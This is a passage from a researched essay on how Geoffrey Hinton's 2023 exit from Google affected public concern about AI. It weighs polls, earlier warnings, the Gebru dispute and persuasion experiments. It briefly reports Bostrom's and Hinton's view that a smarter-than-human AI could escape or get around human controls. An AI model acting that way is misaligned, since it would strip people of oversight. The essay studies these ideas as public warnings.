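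The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In April 2023 at least 80 percent of them had heard of ChatGPT, while about half of the voters in that month's Fox News poll were hardly or not at all familiar with such programs. Prolific respondents may have learned about AI earlier than most people. If so, the series could miss a change in May among people who had paid no attention before.

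### The polls of May and June

A week after Hinton's announcement, Ipsos began a much larger poll for Reuters. It surveyed 4,415 American adults between 9 and 15 May, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, according to The Hill. In Daily Maverick's version of the story, *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), 61 percent agreed that AI could put humanity's future at risk, 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure.

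The South African site's headline is stronger than the poll question. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024), respondents were asked whether they agreed that uncontrollable effects of AI "could be so harmful" that they would risk humankind's future. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could honestly say yes, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

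The Ipsos poll can't show whether Hinton's resignation raised the figure to 61 percent, because Ipsos had not asked the same question in April. Other pollsters had already found widespread worry. In January 2023, three months before the resignation, when most Americans had not heard of Hinton, 55 percent of the 805 people in a Monmouth University telephone poll said they were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

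Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June, three days after the extinction statement. It showed them the statement and asked whether they agreed. After adjusting the results to match the population, it estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Support was lowest among people aged 18 to 24, but a majority of them still agreed.

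Other polls used the same sentence and got different results. YouGov found 55 percent agreement among 2,000 people on 5 June. In July, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, and 70 percent agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares that result with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom about 40 percent agreed. The 15-point gap between the two YouGov polls, taken seven weeks apart, is more probably due to who answered and what other questions they had just read than to a rapid change in public opinion. It is also much larger than any effect one could reasonably expect from Hinton's resignation.

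Questions about probability are even less reliable. In March, the British firm Public First asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1 percent. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 percent, the average was 26 percent, and the most common was about 1 percent. The fifteenfold difference between the medians is weak evidence that fear of extinction grew while Hinton was in the news, because the two surveys collected answers differently. Public First offered six options, including 1 percent, whereas the June respondents had to come up with a number themselves, and people who have no idea often choose a round one.

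### The same question, before and after

Only questions that pollsters repeated in the same words can show a change in opinion. The largest change is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023). Pew asked 11,201 adults between 31 July and 6 August how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 38 percent in December 2022 and a similar share in 2021. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose less, from 26 to 33 percent.

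The table sets this beside four other questions with an answer on each side of 1 May.

| Question to Americans | Before 1 May 2023 | After 1 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 |
| Name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 12%, April 2023 | 15%, April 2024 |
| Think AI that writes text is bad for society (YouGov) | 36%, January 2023 | 34%, May 2023 |
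| Support a six-month pause on some AI development (YouGov) | 58%, April 2023 | 56%, June 2023 |
| Worry at least "a fair amount" about AI's negative effects (Rethink Priorities) | 29%, April 2023 | 32%, June 2023 |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging Hinton's effect because the interval between them is short. Between mid-April and early June, Americans could have read about his resignation, the White House meeting, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement. Support for a pause hardly moved. Worry rose by about three points, but Rethink Priorities warns that the true difference may be negligible. By its estimate, a random American in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a random American in April, and 50 percent would mean no difference.

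There is no need to separate the effects of May's events here, because if together they moved a measure by three points at most, Hinton alone is unlikely to have moved it by more. He could have done so only if something else, such as enjoying ChatGPT, had reassured people in the same weeks. That is possible, since responses to YouGov's question about AI that writes text suggest a slight warming, with the share calling it good for society rising from 13 percent in January to 19 percent in May.

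Pew's 14-point change is harder to explain. The interval between its surveys began two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so it includes the months when coverage was growing fastest, as well as the events of May, June and July. Most of the change may have come before Hinton resigned, which would fit the rise in unprompted awareness by April. Pew's question, in which people choose between concern and excitement, may also detect a change in mood that questions about daily worry miss. Ten of the 14 points came from people who had previously felt both equally, and a small shift in mood may have been enough to change their answer.

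The latest figure in the awareness series that Otto reports, 24 percent, dates from more than a year after the resignation. By then Americans had had much more time to use chatbots and hear warnings from people other than Hinton, so the figure is weak evidence of the resignation's effect.

All these polls surveyed the general public in the United States. Hinton could have greatly influenced a few hundred ministers, editors and researchers without changing any of the numbers in the table.

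## What had earlier warnings achieved, and why were Google's earlier critics heard less?

On 1 May 2014, nine years to the day before Metz's story, The Independent printed a warning about AI by four prominent scientists: the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, had just come out, and the four wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Hawking's warnings were stronger than anything Metz quoted from Hinton. By 2015, according to Nerlich, British newspapers were also quoting his belief that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

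For nearly a decade, therefore, newspapers had carried warnings from people more famous than Hinton that AI might kill everyone. If his warning had more effect than theirs, it can't have been because the idea was new.

### Famous outsiders

Hawking's warnings were easy to publish because he was probably the best-known scientist alive. They were also easy to dismiss, because he worked on black holes and the link with a film helped people treat the danger as part of the entertainment. Tabloids had already nicknamed Cambridge's new research centre on existential risk the "centre for Terminator studies". Hawking's main public request was also narrower than his fears. In 2015 he and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, but governments did not adopt one.

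Elon Musk began giving similar warnings in 2014. He tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", called it humanity's biggest existential threat, and repeatedly asked governments to regulate it early. But he also kept founding companies in the field. In December 2015 he and other investors announced OpenAI, with a promised $1 billion. In 2017 he started Neuralink, which develops brain-computer interfaces, and gave existential risk as his reason. By spring 2023 he was planning a rival to ChatGPT, so critics could call his warnings an attempt to slow down competitors.

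Nick Bostrom had thought about the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone, but few people outside universities knew of him. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a machine more intelligent than people might improve itself quickly and escape their control, so researchers should work out how to prevent this before anyone built one. He compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Nerlich reports that Bostrom ranked AI above global warming as a threat in 2015, eight years before Hinton's milder comparison made headlines. Critics could object that Bostrom was a philosopher reasoning about machines that did not exist.

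The book did influence a small, wealthy audience. Musk recommended it, and in 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped found. The institute published the pause letter in 2023.

By 2022 some specialists thought the story of AI as an existential threat had spread too widely. Participants in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, described superintelligence and existential risk as important subjects that might distract from more pressing ones. One said Bostrom and Tegmark told "wonderful stories", which made the danger easy to talk about but didn't show that it was the greatest danger.

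The public seems to have been familiar with the idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but seldom thought about it. In the winter before Hinton resigned, most Americans in the Monmouth poll said they worried about this threat, but few of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents named AI when asked to come up with possible causes of human extinction.

### Two letters and an essay

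The pause letter of March 2023 was more concrete. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose the halt if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including John Hopfield, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hinton, and Bengio.

Few of the early signatories seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of them, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21. A large majority of respondents did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. They had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. The sample is small and includes only people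 willing to answer, but it suggests that many signed out of general unease rather than fear of extinction.

The letter succeeded in getting attention, but Struckman and Kupiec note that the public learned the opinions of only a few signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark, while hundreds of researchers appeared only as names on a list. That made the letter easier to dismiss, because critics could concentrate on Musk's motives. Sam Altman of OpenAI objected that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Timnit Gebru, the former Google researcher, and others complained that it amplified a science-fiction scenario while neglecting present problems.

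Hinton was not a signatory. He told Jake Tapper (CNN, 2023) that people in China would keep working on AI if people in America stopped, and that it would be very hard to verify whether anyone had stopped.

In early April, 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society, published their own letter. They described AI's benefits as well as its risks, and asked for cooperation and more research rather than a halt. One of them, Eric Horvitz, was chief scientific officer of Microsoft, which was then putting OpenAI's technology into its products. The letter gave reporters little to argue about and is now much less well known than the Future of Life Institute's. Metz notes that Hinton signed neither letter.

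Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger for two decades, thought the pause letter asked for too little. In an essay for Time on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb data centres to enforce it. Without a halt, he expected everyone on Earth to die. A Fox News reporter read out that prediction at a White House briefing, to laughter. Yudkowsky had no university degree and worked at an institute he had co-founded, so he was an outsider even to most AI researchers. A month later, Hinton made a similar argument, that a machine much smarter than people would get around the restrictions they placed on it.

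On 2 May, the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) described warnings about AI as a popular pastime, taken up by Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger. It reported that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention. But Hinton had been an insider for decades, and his earlier warnings had attracted little attention.

### Hinton's earlier warnings

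Hinton was already at Google and a leading figure in his field when he made his gloomy remarks to Bostrom in 2015, but they drew far less coverage than his departure did in May 2023. The remarks appeared in a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom and concerned a danger Hinton thought was decades away.

In a 2021 graduation speech for the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, Hinton said that autonomous weapons worried him much more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'* recalled the speech when he resigned. The speech is good evidence that he didn't yet believe machines would soon take over, and so hadn't spent years at Google hiding that belief.

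The CBS interview of 25 March 2023 is a closer comparison, because ChatGPT was out and Hinton had begun to change his mind. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a forum post, transcribes the passage. The interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity and told Hinton he could "just laugh it off". Hinton put the chance between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and added that it was not inconceivable. He said that if people were sensible, they could try to develop AI so that this didn't happen, but he worried about a political system that needed everybody to be sensible. He also would not completely rule out general-purpose AI within five years.

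The post's author had seen people sharing articles that left out this context. He thought the interview was weak evidence of Hinton's beliefs, and that Hinton seemed more worried about bad actors than about accidents.

By May, Hinton had left Google, but his warnings had also become more definite, so the extra coverage can't all be due to his resignation.

### The paper Google would not put its name to

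Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru was already known for a study of face-classifying software with Joy Buolamwini. The study found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for white men, as Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) recounts. This warning, backed by measurements, had more concrete results than any warning about extinction had achieved. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to American police.

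Later that year Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and other colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy and money, are hard to inspect, and could help people spread disinformation. The title compares these models to parrots, which can repeat speech without understanding it; "stochastic" means that chance affects the output.

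They argued that models learn prejudices from the text they are trained on. Much of that text came from sites with mostly male contributors, such as Reddit, where 67 percent of users were men. In an earlier test by other researchers, GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, completed a sentence about a white man's job with "a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor" and one about a Black man's job by making him a pimp. Filtering out offensive words only partly helps, because it also removes text in which minorities use those words about themselves.

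Google's managers objected to the paper in November 2020. According to Wired, Gebru recalled an internal document with no specific edits, only complaints that the paper treated its subject "casually" and was too bleak. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. The company wanted its employees' names off the paper. Gebru offered to remove hers if Google identified the reviewers and made its process more transparent, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. She also wrote to a group of women colleagues, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling them to stop writing diversity documents because it made no difference. The next day she learned that she no longer worked at Google.

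Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told employees that the company had accepted "her decision to resign", as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. He also said the paper ignored too much relevant research. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but under certain conditions and at a later date. Google instead ended her employment at once, citing her email to colleagues, which it called "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", according to Fortune (2020). Her departure therefore looks much more like a dismissal than a resignation.

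Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work files, reportedly for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies.

These events were widely known. Kahn (2020) reported that more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them at Google, had signed a letter supporting Gebru by 4 December 2020, two days after the news broke. The number later rose to several thousand. Nine members of Congress wrote to Google, Dean apologised in 2021 for how the company had handled her exit, and Google changed its procedures for sensitive research. Time named Gebru one of the most influential people of 2022.

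But most people who heard of Gebru in 2020 heard about her dispute with her employer. Kahn's report began with Google's treatment of a prominent Black researcher who said it had fired her for questioning its commitment to diversity. That was a fair summary of the news, but it did not mention language models. Google's attempt to keep its name off the paper made the paper famous among researchers, but it drew everyone else's attention to the dispute.

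### The objections to Hinton's silence

When Hinton resigned, several people asked why he hadn't spoken out in 2020. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), Mitchell said she was upset by his silence during a decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it a privilege that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

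Meredith Whittaker helped organise employees against Google's work on military drones and left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, while the company says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she described Hinton's interviews as an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not shown up when younger colleagues took real risks. She said she had not seen him at rallies or heard him object when people lost their jobs. She argued that a senior person who stays silent tacitly endorses a workplace that punishes people for raising concerns.

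In *AI's 'Godfather' Should Have Spoken Up Sooner*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued that Hinton's concerns made sense but that voicing them several years earlier would have been more effective (Olson, 2023). She wanted researchers to speak while it mattered, rather than shortly before they retired. She saw a hopeful sign in a tweet by Catherine Olsson of Anthropic, who often thought about when she would quit and said that Hinton's move would influence her.

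On 2 May, Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton first corrected Tapper, who had taken Gebru for a man. He then said that the critics' concerns were "rather different" from his, that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over. He did not say whether he wished he had supported them.

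Hinton gave Rolling Stone a fuller explanation in August. He said he had not interacted with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He repeated that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings would be a more serious threat than bias, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

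This is a reasonable excuse for not taking sides in an employment dispute he knew only at second hand, but a weaker one for saying nothing about whether Google should let its researchers publish unwelcome findings. Google had promised Hinton and his students that freedom when it bought his company, and he could have defended it for Gebru without deciding who was at fault in the dispute. Speaking up might have done some good, and he would have suffered far less for it than Mitchell did.

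Olson's complaint is harder to defend on extinction, since Hinton could hardly have warned in 2021 about something he then thought was a very long way off. But he was already worried about autonomous weapons and political misuse. Olson's column was about how quickly companies released AI, and an earlier warning from Hinton about that might have helped.

Whittaker thought it stunning that anyone could call present harms less than existential. For her, a harm is existential if it threatens the lives or livelihoods of the people who suffer it, while Hinton was using the word in Bostrom's sense, for a threat to humanity as a whole. Hinton's comparison is therefore nearly true by definition, but it doesn't settle which danger deserves attention first. That also depends on how likely each one is, how soon it might come and whether anyone can do something about it. Discrimination by software was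 already happening, while an AI takeover was a possible future event.

Whittaker also pointed out that Hinton had money in AI start-ups. O'Brien names one, Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Hinton had given up his Google salary but kept some financial interests in the industry, although his warnings were unlikely to help these investments.

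### Why the difference?

Hinton differed from Gebru in sex, race, age, rank, subject, timing and manner of leaving, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered, though other cases help a little.

| Who and when | After ChatGPT's launch? | Job | Subject of the warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2015 | No | Stayed at Google | Political misuse, far in the future | A few lines in a profile of Bostrom |
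| Gebru, 2020 | No | Removed by Google | Bias and other harms of language models | Wide coverage, mostly of the dispute |
| Blake Lemoine, 2022 | No | Dismissed by Google | A chatbot he believed was sentient | Worldwide coverage, much of it mocking |
| Bengio, March 2023 | Yes | Stayed at his university | Risks of powerful AI, in the pause letter | One prominent name among many |
| Hinton, March 2023 | Yes | Still at Google | Extinction "not inconceivable" | Modest |
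| Hinton, May 2023 | Yes | Left Google | Machines taking control | A request to talk every two minutes |

Whittaker explains the difference mainly by gender and race. She told Fast Company that the people who raised concerns earliest were generally women, particularly Black women and women of colour, and that the response to Hinton was "we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". Tapper's mistake fits her view, since the presenter of a national news programme could name Gebru as a whistleblower more than two years after the dispute without knowing that she was a woman.

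*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics (Horváthová, 2025), offers some support. Horváthová searched British newspapers for articles about AI as an existential risk from ChatGPT's launch to 30 May 2023. Of the 423 she found, 196 in 33 newspapers were relevant, with a peak in May. In the five she analysed closely, all the sources were men from the global north, and Altman, Musk and Hinton came up often. One of the few women mentioned appeared only because someone had misused her picture.

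Five articles are too few to show what the British press did as a whole, and Horváthová chose them for variety rather than at random. She also says that her left-wing politics and her opposition to talk of distant catastrophes shaped her reading. A larger problem is that she searched only for coverage of existential risk. Gebru thought that subject a distraction, so she would probably appear mainly in articles about bias, which the search would miss. The study is therefore better evidence about who got to speak on existential risk than about whether newspapers ignored women with other concerns.

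The table gives a further reason for caution. Hinton was just as white, male and eminent in 2015 and in March 2023, when few people noticed his warnings, and Bengio had the same Turing Award. Those advantages were therefore not enough to attract wide attention, though they may have been necessary. Nobody can say how newspapers would have treated a Black woman with Hinton's record and message who resigned from Google in May 2023. Very few women had been able to acquire such a record, so the effect of rank can't be neatly separated from the effects of gender and race.

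The subject of the warnings also mattered, because extinction threatens every reader, while many readers could assume that biased software would harm someone else. Rumman Chowdhury, who later led Twitter's ethics team, suggested to Rolling Stone that wealthy white men worry about AI setting off nuclear weapons because they don't suffer from inequality. Hinton's warning was also easier for companies to accept because he praised Google and blamed competition, whereas Gebru and Mitchell accused Google of something specific that it could have stopped at once.

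But Hawking, Yudkowsky and Lemoine did not get a respectful hearing, even though their subjects were dramatic. The press also covered present harms in 2023. In the Swedish studies of news coverage, articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones. The critics' concerns were getting more space than ever, even if the critics themselves were not always quoted.

Timing is probably the main reason for the difference. In December 2020 very few people had used a large language model, and most readers had never heard of the technology Gebru was warning about. By May 2023 millions had tried one. Gebru received more attention for the same warnings once chatbots arrived, as we would expect if timing was important. Fortune (2023) profiled her on 22 May as one of many voices calling for urgent regulation, and Rolling Stone published its long article in August. Buolamwini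 discussed facial recognition with President Biden that summer.

Hinton was much more prominent than Gebru in May 2023. Timing can't explain the difference, because both were speaking to the same public that month. Editors prefer what is new, even if an older warning is better documented. Hinton had just changed his mind and left Google, while Gebru had been "yelling about this for a long time", as she told Rolling Stone.

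The way Hinton left also helped him. Google gave its own account of why Gebru and Mitchell had left, so reporters had to weigh an accusation against a denial, and readers could attribute a warning to a grievance. Nobody disputed that Hinton had left voluntarily, and Dean thanked him. This difference is unfair to people whose employers dismiss them for what they say, since they have usually taken the greater risk. Whittaker also objected to Hinton's remark that speaking is easier after leaving. She said it may be easier but isn't more effective, because employees who stay can collectively refuse to do the work.

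### Do extinction stories draw concern away from present harms?

Besides complaining about who got the credit, Mitchell and Whittaker thought Hinton's warning would make people care less about harm that was already happening. Gomez, who worked in the industry, similarly said that talk of extinction hurt practical policy efforts.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used Americans, the second Americans and Britons, and the third and largest 4,800 Americans. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Each participant saw five items about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation,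 or five about benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Participants then rated outcomes on, among other things, how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18, though they should have fallen if the critics were right.

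The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had seen the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the study's many comparisons, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely.

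This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a month of interviews with Hinton, because participants read only five short items. They could also rate every danger as highly as they liked, while newspapers, research funders and parliaments have limited space, money and time and have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

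The risk of human extinction from AI gained a place on political agendas in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people judge such risks, mentions discussions in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. In June, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today, so critics were still making the old objection after Hinton's resignation. Yet O'Brien reported that European lawmakers were also speeding up work on broad AI rules that spring, which suggests that governments could address both present and future risks. Finding out whether one subject displaced the other would require comparing budgets, hearings and regulators' staff time before and after May 2023.

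## Does a warning persuade more when it comes from a convert who gives something up?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that a few headlines can change how people rate AI's dangers, but the researchers did not vary who gave the warning. In May 2023, Times readers heard it from Hinton, who had helped build the technology, now feared it, and had left his job before talking about it at length. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested parts of the idea that such a history makes a warning more convincing, mostly on topics far from AI, and their results only partly support it.

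Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. In an experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed one article, about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, to either Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later their advantage had largely disappeared. One explanation is that readers discount claims from a source they distrust, but later remember the claims and forget where they came from. If Hinton's warning worked the same way, his name would have helped most in the first weeks.

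The resignation could affect Hinton's credibility only by making him seem more trustworthy. It couldn't make him more expert, since he knew as much about neural networks in March, when he still worked for Google, as he did in May.

### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether even a disreputable speaker could be convincing. Participants read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* uses the criminal as an example of how people tend to trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

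In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two kinds of bias that an audience may suspect in a speaker. The speaker's background may have given them a one-sided view of the facts, or they may know better and adjust what they say to please somebody. Participants read a speech in which a politician took the side of the environment against a polluting company. Some had learned beforehand that he had ties to business, or that his audience did, and so expected him to defend the company. When he didn't, they thought him less biased and agreed with him more than did readers who had expected an environmentalist speech. In a review of such research, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) write that people find speakers more trustworthy and their message more valid when the speakers don't take the side that benefits them.

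Hinton's warning defied two expectations. Someone who has worked on neural networks for half a century would normally see the good in them, so his fear was surprising whether or not he worked at Google. The other expectation, that he would adjust his words to please his employer, applied only while he worked there.

This complicates the idea that resigning made him more believable. A Google vice president who warns about AI is speaking against his own interest. Once he leaves, he no longer has that interest, so he gives up less by warning. By this reasoning, the CBS interview in March should have been more credible than the Times article in May. Hinton thought that people would find his praise of Google more credible once he had left, and these experiments support that view, since people expect employees to praise their company. They give less support to the idea that leaving also makes a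 warning more credible.

Readers may suspect that an employee who gives a mild warning is holding back a stronger one. If so, Hinton's departure would suggest to them that they were now hearing everything he thought, though it would not make him seem more honest.

### What a sacrifice is worth

Economists would call the resignation a costly signal, an act that people believe because it would be a sacrifice for someone who did not mean it. Michael Spence used the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful for the job. If studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will finish, so employers can infer something about a person's ability from a degree. Similarly, anyone can call AI dangerous, but people are less likely to give up a career to do so if they don't believe it.

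How much such a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were grave, and how likely if it were not. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate this. In each row, the listener starts out believing there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is grave.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is grave | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's belief after the warning |
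|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to lose | 60% | 30% | About 18% |
| Gives up a career to speak | 40% | 5% | About 47% |
| Was retiring anyway | 40% | 15% | About 23% |

In 1,000 hypothetical situations of this kind, the danger is grave in 100, and a speaker with nothing to lose gives a warning in 60 of those. The danger isn't grave in the other 900, but the same speaker gives a warning in 270 of them. Of the 330 warnings, 60 are correct, or about 18 percent.

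A speaker who must give up a career to warn the public gives fewer warnings, both correct and false. Of the 85 warnings that remain, 40 are correct and 45 are false, so about 47 percent are correct. Having to give up a career prevents a third of the correct warnings but five-sixths of the false ones, which makes the remaining warnings more reliable for the listener. If the speaker was about to retire, leaving again means giving up little. False warnings rise to 135, and only 40 of 175 warnings are correct.

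Hinton was probably closest to the third row, since he had been planning to retire. But by casting doubt on the work that had made him famous, he did risk something a pension can't replace. The value of his departure as evidence might therefore fall between the second and third rows.

Audiences could judge only by what they had heard. Metz reported that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely, so the second row would apply to his readers. The BBC's audience could learn on the same day that Hinton was also retiring, so the third row would apply to them. With these invented numbers, learning about his retirement lowers the listener's belief by 24 percentage points.

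A sacrifice also doesn't rule out an honest mistake, because someone who sincerely misjudges the danger may give up as much as someone who judges it correctly. If 15 percent of experts would sincerely mistake a harmless technology for a grave danger and resign over it, the false-alarm rate would be 15 percent, as in the third row. The listener's belief should then again rise to only about 23 percent, however much each expert had given up.

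### Do audiences reason this way?

The calculation describes a careful listener, but real audiences may respond quite differently. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues summarise an early experiment, published by Donald Dutton in 1973, that resembles Hinton's case. Dutton's speakers had given up a comfortable position to take up a new one, apparently on principle. Participants trusted these "mavericks" more than speakers who repeated their organisation's official line, and the mavericks also changed more opinions.

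A change of mind may make a warning more persuasive even when nobody resigns. Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, gave people a message against alcohol that some believed came from a former alcoholic and others from a lifelong teetotaller. Participants rated the former alcoholic more favourably and found his message more persuasive, even when the wording was identical. Ratings were higher still when he wrote in the first person, and when he had once drunk far more than the participants.

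If that finding applies to Hinton, his long commitment to neural networks made his warning about them more credible. But a former alcoholic knows things about drinking that a teetotaller doesn't, so participants may have been responding to experience as much as to conversion. Levine and Valle also measured what participants thought of the message, not whether they drank less.

Lyons and colleagues ran a larger test in the spring of 2017, with 727 American adults and a real convert. Mark Lynas, an environmental activist, had helped lead the campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops and then came to support them. Each participant watched one of three videos edited from a speech he gave in 2013:

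- In the first, which lasted 90 seconds, he only made the case for GM crops.
- In the second, which was slightly shorter, he listed what he used to believe, called it a set of myths, and made the same case.
- In the third, which lasted over three minutes, he also explained how he had changed his mind. He had noticed that he was defending science on climate change while ignoring it on GM crops, and had gone back to read the research.

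Lyons and colleagues expected that conversion might work as a costly signal, since people who change sides can lose friends, standing and income. If so, viewers of the second and third videos should have found Lynas more credible. On a seven-point scale, they rated his credibility only 0.02 and 0.13 points higher, differences that could be due to chance. They did rate his arguments as stronger, by 0.28 points for both videos. The paper, subtitled "Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals", also found that people who thought the arguments strong tended to favour GM crops.

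The evidence for that subtitle has gaps. Lyons and colleagues asked people about GM crops before asking about the arguments, so some may have rated the arguments highly because they already liked the crops. The overall effect on attitudes also seems small. Adding the separate effects in their statistical model gives an improvement of about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) for the second video and a sixth for the third.

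The experiment may also have underestimated any advantage of being a convert, because 54 percent of the comparison group, who watched the first video, thought that Lynas had changed his mind even though he had not mentioned it. Over 90 percent of the other viewers thought so.

Converts also tend to present both sides of an argument, so it is hard to tell whether this or the conversion makes them persuasive. Lyons told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the message worked better because Lynas presented his old beliefs and then refuted them. A speaker who had never held those beliefs could also present and refute them. In Metz's article, Hinton says his forecast has changed, but he doesn't go through his old reasons and explain what was wrong with them. He did more of that in the longer interviews that followed.

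Dutton's result and the later one may both be right. Dutton's speakers had given up a career, whereas Lynas had changed his mind and lost some allies. Audiences may need to see a real sacrifice before they trust someone more, in which case Hinton's resignation would have helped him in a way that Lynas's conversion did not. Alternatively, the older effect might shrink in a larger and more varied sample. Lyons and colleagues also point out that a shift from supporting something to opposing it may work differently from Lynas's shift, which went the other way. Hinton's change was closer to the kind they didn't study, since he had started to worry about a technology.

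In a later experiment, reported in *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues tested messages from converts on people with more at stake, American adults who had not been vaccinated against COVID-19. These messages improved the participants' opinion of vaccination more than one-sided appeals did, but did not directly reduce their resistance to getting the vaccine. This supports the finding that converts can change attitudes, which are easier to change than behaviour.

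According to the University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, the researchers think the convert's similarity to readers was important. Unvaccinated readers probably recognised their own beliefs in the convert's earlier ones, began to doubt their own judgement, and examined the arguments more closely. Most newspaper readers had little in common with Hinton, and many had no opinion on when machines would become smarter than people. The people most like him were other AI researchers who had also thought the danger was decades away. If his conversion had an unusual effect on anyone, it may well have been on them, and that effect would not show up in opinion polls.

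### Two tests with articles about Hinton

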